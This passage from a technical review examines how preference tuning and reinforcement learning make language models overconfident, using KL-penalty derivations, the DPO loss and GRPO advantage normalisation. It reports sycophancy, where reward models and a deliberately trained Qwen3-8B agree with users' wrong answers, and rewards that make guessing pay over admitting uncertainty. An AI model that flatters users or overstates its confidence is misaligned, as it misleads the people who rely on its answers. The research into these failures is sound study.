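When the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B answered GSM8K directly, it was right 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.86, which puts its average stated confidence at about 98% and left little room for it to rise. High stated confidence already appears before instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52 for the percentages stated by six base models. The wording of the training text may contribute. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that some subjects in pretraining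 text use confident or hedged phrases more often than others, so a model may copy the tone of a subject regardless of the model's own uncertainty.

Plain PPO may also have had little effect because its prompts never asked for confidence ratings. The reward model had few ratings to score, so ratings could increase only if its preference for a confident tone in other wording carried over to them. When the prompts did ask for ratings, the sum of accuracy and ECE rose to 98.0%, compared with 95.6% for plain PPO. Developers therefore have more reason to check their reward model for this bias if their training prompts ask for confidence ratings.

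Preference tuning doesn't always affect how well a model's hedging matches its uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) scored this match for Tulu3-8B before and after DPO, using prompts without special instructions. The average over ten datasets was 0.40 both times, though scores rose on some datasets and fell on others.

### Rewarding agreement with the user

Judges may also prefer responses that agree with them. Current reward models show sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where each model had given its highest score to the right answer. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

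Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training on such a reward harms calibration. He compared three versions of Qwen3-8B:

- the original model
- a control with ordinary supervised tuning on 3,000 correct answers from TriviaQA
- a sycophantic version, which he trained with GRPO for 750 steps

The sycophantic reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Words that expressed certainty increased the reward by up to 0.5. Sahoo then measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions.

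| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Supervised control | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Sycophantic | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

ECE was 0.006 higher in the sycophantic version than in the original, but neither this difference (p = 0.38) nor the difference from the control (p = 0.41) is statistically significant. There was no collapse. Sahoo uses the word in the title for the condition he thinks the trend points towards, and describes the measured change as directional.

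He also fitted a correction to each version's probabilities on held-out questions. Afterwards, ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic version and 0.037 for the control, and he interprets the difference as a lasting effect of the sycophantic reward. But the original model had the highest ECE after the same correction, at 0.060, so the difference is not convincing evidence of harm.

The experiment makes a large effect under these conditions unlikely, but it couldn't reliably detect a small one, since each interval is about 0.05 wide. The treatment may also have been weak. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the model was rewarded for confident language as well as agreement.

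### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Sahoo rewarded what the model wrote but measured the probabilities of the options A to D. Rewarding the wording doesn't necessarily change those probabilities. Suppose a model answers "B" with 70% probability and then writes a confidence of 7 out of 10. Training could raise that stated confidence to 10 while leaving the token probability of B at 70%.

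Some evidence suggests that models produce stated confidence separately from token probabilities. The base models that Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested had token-probability ECEs of only 0.04 to 0.10, even though the percentages they stated were poorly calibrated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to a small set of internal components whose activity depended little on whether the answer was right. Adjusting ten of them greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence. The researchers have not yet compared these components before and after preference tuning, so it isn't clear which stage of training creates them.

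A biased reward could still affect token probabilities indirectly, because PPO rewards the whole response, including the answer. If a model writes higher confidence ratings after its most likely answers, a bonus for high ratings would also make those answers more likely. Testing this would require measuring both token probabilities and stated confidence in the assistants Leng and colleagues trained, but they reported ECE only for stated confidence.

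Bias in the judges can't explain all the miscalibration that follows preference tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B with DPO on pairs built from answer keys. For classification questions, the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label, so no judge's preference for confident wording could affect the choice. Calibration was still worse than after supervised tuning on the same data, which suggests that the DPO objective itself can concentrate probability on the preferred answer.

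## Preference objectives: from Mistral to Zephyr

Preference tuning can raise a model's confidence even if the judges don't prefer confident wording. Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B, a base model, with two Zephyr models built from it, one trained with supervised instruction tuning and the other with DPO as well. They again measured sampled confidence on open-ended questions, and only the DPO model was badly miscalibrated.

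The two Zephyr models were given the same prompts and differ by one stage of training, so instruction tuning can't explain the gap between them. Wording is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that only learns to drop its hedges still gives the same mix of answers, and so its sampled confidence doesn't change.

The evidence covers only one model lineage, and the paper shows the errors only in charts, so their ranking is clearer than their size. The theory behind the experiment gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but it doesn't predict overconfidence in particular. To explain that, we need to look at what preference tuning optimizes.

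### Reward with a KL penalty

In RLHF, the model π learns to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before preference tuning and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. A small β makes moving cheap.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The starting model gives the first one probability p, the tuned model gives it q, and the rewards are r₁ and r₂. The objective is then

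q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Its slope is zero when

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β.

The left side is the log-odds of the first response, so tuning adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds. For any number of responses, the same calculation gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model splits its probability 60/40 and the first response scores one point higher:

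| β | Added to the log-odds | Probability of the first response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.997% |

If the first response is right 60% of the time, the starting model was calibrated and the model tuned at β = 0.5 is overconfident by 32 points. This calculation doesn't depend on how the responses are worded. The reward gap could come from careful judges who prefer the first response because it is right more often.

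A rise in confidence can be justified, because the judgements may contain new information. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with e^(gap/β) in place of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a judge who picks the right answer 75% of the time prefers the first response. The likelihood ratio is 3 to 1, so confidence in that response should rise from 60% to 82%. The objective produces 82% only if gap/β is ln 3, or about 1.10. But developers choose β to control how far the model drifts from its starting point, not to match the judges' reliability.

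The formula also describes the end point of training, which a short run may never reach. *Know When You're Wrong* examines the updates along the way. Under PPO, a response gains probability if its reward is even slightly higher than expected, and many such updates can make it nearly certain. With a KL penalty, its probability stops growing at the level given by the formula, but for a small β that level is close to 100%.

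### What the DPO loss leaves free

DPO starts from the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every response to a prompt. Putting this into the reward model's loss from the previous section makes the constant cancel and leaves

−ln σ(β [ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]).

The loss depends on how much the ratio between the two responses has changed, not on the probability of either. For example, these two outcomes have the same loss:

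| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Outcome A | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Outcome B | 10% | 1.25% | 88.75% |

In both outcomes the ratio rises from 2 to 8, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. *Know When You're Wrong* argues that a model must become overconfident in the preferred responses to do well on this loss. Outcome B is a counterexample, because the chosen response loses half its probability. But when a question has only two possible answers, their probabilities sum to 100%, so a higher ratio does mean higher confidence in the chosen one.

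The loss also favors very large changes in the ratio. Preference data usually contain one verdict per pair, and the loss on that verdict keeps falling as the ratio grows. To predict the verdict with 90% probability at β = 0.1, the model has to multiply the ratio by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This takes an average factor of only 1.12 per token if both responses are 200 tokens long, but if each response is a single letter, the entire change falls on one token and turns an even split between the letters into near-certainty.

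Short answers should therefore be especially vulnerable. The Qwen3-4B experiment from the previous section, which built its pairs from answer keys, fits this prediction. DPO made confidence less reliable, while supervised tuning on the same data cut average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found a related effect in a model that checks its own work. The researchers trained it with DPO on pairs whose chosen responses they had marked as correct. Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors when rechecking its answers. A version trained only on forward reasoning flagged 44.7%, and even one trained only on backward checking flagged only 46.3%. However, DPO also raised accuracy, and the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. The paper suggests lower diversity and the "correct" marks as possible causes,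 but doesn't test them separately.

Self-checks have another weakness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. This bias alone can't explain the fall, because the model was also checking its own answers before DPO.

The DPO loss can also improve calibration if both responses in a pair make the same claims but state different confidences. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) takes a response that states a confidence for each of its claims, corrects the confidences that don't match the facts, and uses the corrected version as the chosen response. Where two responses share their opening text, the probabilities of those tokens cancel in the loss, so training acts mainly on the part that differs, here the stated confidence. In an ordinary pair, the answers themselves differ,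 so training acts on them.

### Preference collapse

If judges choose response A over response B 60% of the time, a model that matched them would write A in 60% of the cases where it writes either. A tuned model often favours A much more heavily, a failure researchers call preference collapse.

The KL formula shows how this happens. A reward model that has correctly learned the 60:40 preference scores the first response 0.405 higher than the second. If the starting model favours neither response, tuning with β = 1 gives a 60/40 split, which matches the judges. With β = 0.1, the same correct rewards give 98/2.

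Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose that the collapse extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. They measured token-probability confidence in four released models, then tried several repairs, including temperature scaling and label smoothing. In another, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), they trained each model on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and the medical exam dataset MedMCQA. The table gives results on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

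| Model | ECE as released | After temperature scaling | After label smoothing | After CFT | Accuracy, released → CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

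CFT reduced ECE by 65% to 88%. Higher accuracy explains little of this for the Llama model, whose accuracy rose by under two points while its ECE fell by 17 points. For Olmo 2, whose ECE fell by ten points, higher accuracy could explain up to four of them.

Despite its name, this version of CFT is ordinary supervised tuning on the answer letter. Xiao and colleagues tried adding an explicit calibration term but left it out because it made little difference at this stage. Plain cross-entropy succeeded here, even though supervised tuning on multiple-choice questions produced overconfidence in other experiments. These models started out very overconfident and got at least a third of the questions wrong, so the loss penalized their confidence on many training examples.

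CFT also preserved most of what the models had learned from preference tuning. On UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, the Llama model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 73.0% of pairs before CFT and 74.6% after. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses from before and after CFT, it chose the CFT version between 46% and 62% of the time.

The repair doesn't prove that preference collapse was the cause, since cross-entropy should reduce overconfidence from any source. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it only as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user conversations. It also gave the preferred UltraFeedback response the higher probability in only 23% of pairs, compared with 71% to 75% for the other three models. If Vicuna never had preference tuning, preference collapse can't explain its ECE of 0.142. The Llama row is also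 doubtful evidence about DPO alone, because the appendix links to the final Tulu 3 release, which had a round of RLVR after DPO.

The evidence that CFT beats temperature scaling is weaker than the evidence that it beats doing nothing. On ARC-Challenge, which neither method had used, CFT gave a much lower ECE for Olmo 2 and Mistral, but temperature scaling did slightly better for Llama and Vicuna. Xiao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 14 bins instead of ten. CFT did better in five of the eight comparisons, and the ECE of the CFT-tuned Olmo 2 on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.023 to 0.057, although the model and its answers were the same.

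### Is there a limit to calibration at high accuracy?

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when calibration can be repaired without losing accuracy. They define a target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than the target is in the "calibratable regime", where it could reach zero ECE and keep its accuracy. A model more accurate than the target is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error must remain.

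The second half follows from the definition. If a model with 65% accuracy had zero ECE, it would itself be the target, and the threshold would be at least 65%. Xiao and colleagues also bound the distance between a model's option probabilities and the target's. For any accuracy a and target accuracy a*, some model with accuracy a is within 2 × |a* − a| of the target, and every such model is at least C × |a* − a| away, for a constant C they leave undetermined. Class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all the options instead of only the top one, can't exceed this distance.

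Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the threshold for a given architecture is an open problem. The proofs of the two distance bounds assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could give 100% to every right answer, which would put the threshold at 100% and leave the non-calibratable regime empty. A lower threshold must therefore come from limits on what real networks can learn, which the theory doesn't measure.

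Their evidence for a trade-off comes from a second method, regularized CFT, which trains the model to predict the text of both the questions and the answers and adds a calibration term. The method sorts the training questions into ten bins by confidence, and the term pulls the model's confidence toward the accuracy in each bin. The table compares this training without the term and with it at the weight the researchers recommend.

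| Model | ECE, without → with | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.088 → 0.090 | 89.6% → 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.122 → 0.047 | 83.2% → 60.2% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.100 → 0.099 | 88.5% → 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.098 → 0.098 | 90.9% → 83.0% |

In three of the four models, the calibration term reduced accuracy and left ECE almost unchanged. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and it lost 23 points of accuracy. When trained on the calibration term alone, the Llama model reached an ECE of 0.0002 by guessing, with an accuracy of 25%. This method reduced accuracy in these runs, but another method might not.

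The high accuracy is also specific to the three training datasets. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, models scored within 1.4 points of each other after regularized and plain CFT. Because the gain doesn't carry over to these questions, it is weak evidence that the models have passed a general limit.

### GPT-4 and repair by temperature

The best-known measurement of this kind of damage is older and comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The model's ECE on part of MMLU was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training, which included PPO. This is about a tenfold increase, though the final error is still half the smallest error among the four models above.

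Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves. But the figures don't separate the effects of the two stages, so either one alone could have caused the whole decline in calibration.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that their RLHF models looked very poorly calibrated, but that a simple adjustment, dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5, fixed most of the problem.

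The KL formula suggests when this should work. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same number, so it can undo tuning that multiplied them. Preference tuning instead adds gap/β. The two match only if the reward gap is proportional to the starting log-odds, which means that the reward favours an answer more strongly the more likely the model already thought it was. Compare this with a reward that adds the same amount everywhere:

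| Calibrated confidence before tuning | Log-odds multiplied by 2.5 | Log-odds increased by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 92% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

A temperature of 2.5 reverses both changes in the middle column. In the last column, reversing the first change takes a temperature of 5.9 and reversing the second takes 1.9, so no single temperature reverses both. Kadavath and colleagues' result therefore suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated differences already present in their models, and that the models kept the information about which answers were doubtful.

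Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the ECE on familiar kinds of question in the models that Xiao and colleagues tested. Removing the rest would require a correction that varies with the question or the confidence level. Jin and colleagues propose training the parameters of such a correction together with the model. One objective discourages overconfidence by favouring higher entropy, and another preserves the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

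### When PPO did no further harm

Zhu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with all this. They tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca for three epochs, then ran PPO for three more. ECE didn't rise significantly on ordinary text, facts or MMLU, and it didn't get worse as PPO went on. They conclude that RLHF may not further harm the calibration of an instruction-tuned model.

One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for PPO, as they had in the instruction-tuning runs where ECE stayed almost steady. But Xiao and colleagues also trained with a form of LoRA, and the Llama model's ECE still changed by 0.17. Their adapters had a rank of 128, compared with 16 for the PPO run, so they could make more complex changes to the weights. Zhu and colleagues didn't run PPO with full tuning, so LoRA's effect on their PPO result is unknown.

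A model's confidence before preference training could also matter. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a confidence of 60% by 32 points but a confidence of 95% by only four. A model that instruction tuning has already made overconfident therefore has less room to get worse, whereas the supervised Zephyr model was still fairly well calibrated when DPO began. This would explain the contrast between the two studies on questions where the Alpaca model was already nearly certain. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary text, where many different tokens can come next and confidence near 100% is rarely justified.

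The preference data are a third possible explanation. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, an older open model, responded to the Alpaca instructions, and GPT-4 ranked the responses. The three models differ greatly in ability, so the reward model may have learned mainly to recognize generally good responses. Such a reward could improve the model's writing without distinguishing between option A and option B on an exam question. The reward gap between the options would then be close to zero, in which case the KL formula predicts no change in confidence.

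Alternatively, PPO may have barely changed the model. The paper doesn't report the KL coefficient, how much the reward rose, or how far the model moved from its starting point. A weak run would produce the same flat ECE as a strong run with a reward that doesn't harm calibration. Measuring the rise in reward and the change in the model would be the simplest way to distinguish the two, before repeating the experiment with full tuning or a better-calibrated starting model.

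The result is therefore compatible with the derivation, which predicts overconfidence only when the reward separates the candidate answers and β is small enough. But it counts against the broader claim that RLHF always worsens calibration, and so do other results. Sahoo's sycophantic reward left token-probability ECE almost unchanged, and plain PPO slightly lowered the ECE of stated confidence in experiments by Leng and colleagues. For sampled and token-probability confidence, the controlled evidence of harm is stronger for DPO than for PPO, though it comes mainly from Zephyr and one Qwen3-4B experiment. None of these studies ran both methods on the same preference data from the same starting model, so the difference could still come from the data.

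## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers: Qwen3-8B under GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers, so a judge's preference for confident wording can't affect the reward. Confidence can still become too high, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

### Why guessing pays

In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%. The average right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model always answers A, which gives it a sampled confidence of 100% but an accuracy of 60%.

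This is a problem only when the model can't tell the two kinds of case apart. If it could, it would always be right, and full confidence would be justified. A model may become that accurate on its training problems, which it sees repeatedly, and then be just as certain on new problems that it gets wrong. Some extra certainty could improve calibration at first, since base models that reason before answering tend to be underconfident when confidence is measured by sampling.

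A right-or-wrong reward also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* similarly argues that if a benchmark scores "I don't know" as an error, developers who choose models by their benchmark scores will favour models that guess.

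Penalizing errors would change this. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%.

Rewarding guesses doesn't directly reward high stated confidence, since a model could guess and then write that it is only 10% sure. But when the reward doesn't depend on the stated number, nothing in the training keeps that number accurate.

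### What GRPO did to Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues measured the effect on the post-trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode. They trained it using GRPO without a KL penalty for about 120 steps on DeepScaler, a collection of mathematics problems, drawing eight responses to each problem.

Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE computed only over the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These two figures are averages over five mathematics tests in their full results, although their text attributes them to AIME 2024. On AIME 2024 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

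The other averages over the five tests are less clear-cut:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| PCE, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Accuracy when the prompt asks for confidence | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| PCE, stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
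| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both stated confidence and token probabilities, and PCE fell for stated confidence. The claim that GRPO made calibration worse therefore depends only on the PCE of token probabilities. That measure is doubtful because PCE is a part of ECE and can't be larger, yet after GRPO it was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. At least one of these values can't follow the published formula.

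As a rough check, average confidence rose by about 10 points and accuracy by 11, so overall overconfidence should have hardly changed. In the same paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, calibration error (ECE) fell after GRPO in nine of ten comparisons. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm to Qwen3-8B, because a change in average confidence alone can't cause it.

The meaning of the confidence figures is also unclear. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response. For a 500-token solution to have a product of 0.88, the average token would need a probability of 0.9997. An average of 0.88 looks much more like a per-token figure, which would mean they corrected for length. A per-token figure mainly measures how predictable the text is. A model can write each step of a solution with 98% probability and still reach the wrong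 answer, so there is no strong reason to expect this figure to equal accuracy.

GRPO caused underconfidence instead of overconfidence in a study that measured confidence differently. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It measured confidence with a probe, a small, separately trained network that predicts from the model's internal vectors whether the model will reach the right answer. Over five mathematics tests, ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.130 while PCE stayed at about 0.065, so the added error was underconfidence. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.1% while average confidence fell from about 73% to 69%. The probe's estimate is based on information inside the model and may differ a good deal from the confidence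 the model would write.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy is DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The reasoning tokens get the usual right-or-wrong reward. The confidence tokens get a separate reward,

−|stated confidence − target|,

where the target is halfway between the accuracy of the whole group of responses and the correctness of this response. If six of eight responses are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Each reward changes the probabilities of its own tokens only.

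After DCPO, average accuracy on the five tests was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence after GRPO. The separation seems to matter, at least in this setup, because without it accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

The theory behind it is weaker. Ma and colleagues prove that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration in an overconfident model. If right responses tend to have higher confidence, making them more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the effect on calibration, although the same training raises accuracy. If accuracy can change too and the calibration loss is squared error, there is a conflict only when

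covariance of confidence and correctness > variance of correctness.

If the model gets a question right half the time, the variance of correctness is 0.25. If confidence has the reported variance of 0.006, its covariance with correctness can be at most √(0.25 × 0.006) = 0.039. Training for accuracy would then reduce overconfidence, which fits the fall in ECE under plain GRPO.

The confidence reward also isn't a proper score, although the paper's guarantee of calibration assumes one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and can't tell which of its responses are right. The targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. Because the reward uses absolute error, the model does best by always stating 0.8, the more common target, which is 20 points too high. With squared error, it would do best by stating 0.6.

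### How GRPO distorts a proper reward

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO made models overconfident even with a proper reward rather than a right-or-wrong one. The models forecast the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome.

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model learned which of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, to give for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B forecast whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments, and the test questions covered disturbances that were not in the training data.

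The algorithms differ in how they turn a response's reward into an advantage, the number that determines whether the response becomes more or less likely:

| Algorithm | Calculation of the advantage | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward minus a learned prediction of the reward | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| RLOO | Reward minus the mean of the other responses in the group | 0.002 | 0.040 |
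| GRPO | Reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | Reward minus the group's mean | 0.002 | 0.036 |

On the artificial questions, GRPO pushed the forecast to 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and to 1% for every category with a true rate below 50%. Accuracy was almost the same under all four algorithms, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on the artificial questions and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the gene experiments.

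To see why, let p be the true probability of "yes" and r(f, 1) and r(f, 0) the rewards for a forecast f after "yes" and "no". Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's forecasts after each outcome. The true advantage of the forecast is

A(f) = p [r(f, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p) [r(f, 0) − μ₀].

For a group of G responses, GRPO without division gives (G − 1)/G × A(f) on average. This has the right sign for every forecast and differs only in scale. With division, the average is approximately

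p [r(f, 1) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − p) [r(f, 0) − μ₀] / σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of a group's rewards after "yes" and "no". (The algorithm adds a tiny constant to each to avoid dividing by zero.) All the responses in a group face the same outcome, so the divisor depends on that outcome. When forecasts are mostly above 50%, rewards vary more after "no", which makes σ₀ larger than σ₁. The division then shrinks the penalty for being too confident.

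Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the responses forecast 70% and half 90%. After "yes", the 90% forecast earns 0.251 more. After "no", it earns 1.099 less. On average it earns

0.7 × 0.251 − 0.3 × 1.099 = −0.154

relative to the accurate forecast, so training should make it less likely. But in each case the two rewards lie exactly one standard deviation either side of the group's mean. After division, the 90% forecast has an advantage of +1 after "yes" and −1 after "no", for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. GRPO makes the worse forecast more likely, because a frequent small gain now counts for as much as a rare large loss. The same calculation favours 99% over 90%, which explains why the forecasts ended at the extremes.

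This doesn't explain the rise in Qwen3-8B's confidence, because a right-or-wrong reward behaves differently. Suppose six of eight responses give answer A and two give B. The rewards are six ones and two zeros if A is right, and two ones and six zeros if B is right. The standard deviation is 0.433 in both cases, so dividing by it changes the size of the updates but not their balance. Without the division, always answering A would still be the best policy. PPO and RLOO produced calibrated forecasts here because the reward was proper, so their result is no reason to expect calibration with a right-or-wrong reward.

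### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues proposed a reward for question answering that includes a proper score. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². In the example with two answers, stating the true probability earns 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. The best policy is therefore to give the likelier answer and state 60%. Sampled confidence would still be 100%, so RLCR is a method for calibrating stated confidence only.

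A model trained only on the Brier term could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. The correctness term removes that incentive, since such an answer earns 0 and any other answer with calibrated confidence earns more. Damani and colleagues note that the logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this because its penalties have no limit. With that score, answer A in the example, at a stated confidence of 60%, would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

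They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

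| Test and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Other datasets, RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR rows are some of the clearest evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can harm stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the model's Brier score was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model gets these scores if it states 100% confidence in almost every answer. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other datasets, accuracy stayed nearly the same and the increase in confidence raised ECE.

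RLCR largely fixed this on HotpotQA and roughly halved ECE on the other datasets, to 0.21, which is still high. On those other datasets, the model's confidence levels for different answers to the same question also tended to sum to more than 100%. Training a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the RLVR model's answers gave an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, which is almost as good but requires running two large models.

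Most of the improvement comes from RLCR's reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that RLCR also has the model write before giving its confidence. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without any analysis still reached 0.09.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues criticize RLCR for reducing accuracy, but a later comparison on the same model found no such reduction. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR and with five methods that also reward accurate confidence. The table compares RLVR with RLCR on mathematics. All the ECE figures are for stated confidence.

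| Study | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE, RLVR → RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.372 → 0.139 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.315 → 0.145 |

For Ma and colleagues' GRPO model, the table gives accuracy when the prompt asks for confidence. Without that request, the model scored 60.4%, and compared with that score, RLCR appears to lose four points of accuracy instead of one. Asking for confidence evidently lowered the accuracy of the GRPO model, which had never trained on such prompts. RLCR did train on them, so its true loss in that study could be between one and four points.

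The advantage of separate rewards also shrank in the newer comparison. DCPO had 64.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.122 on mathematics. On general reasoning, its ECE of 0.324 was slightly worse than RLCR's 0.312. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* found a trade-off when it increased the weight on the Brier term, so the balance between the two terms may matter more than whether they share a reward.

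Wang and colleagues also reproduced the pattern in Damani and colleagues' RLVR results. After RLVR, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics, which the model was trained on, but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general reasoning. Accuracy on general reasoning fell by 1.5 points, so about three points of the rise in ECE must come from something else, most likely higher confidence.

### Confidence that stays on a few values

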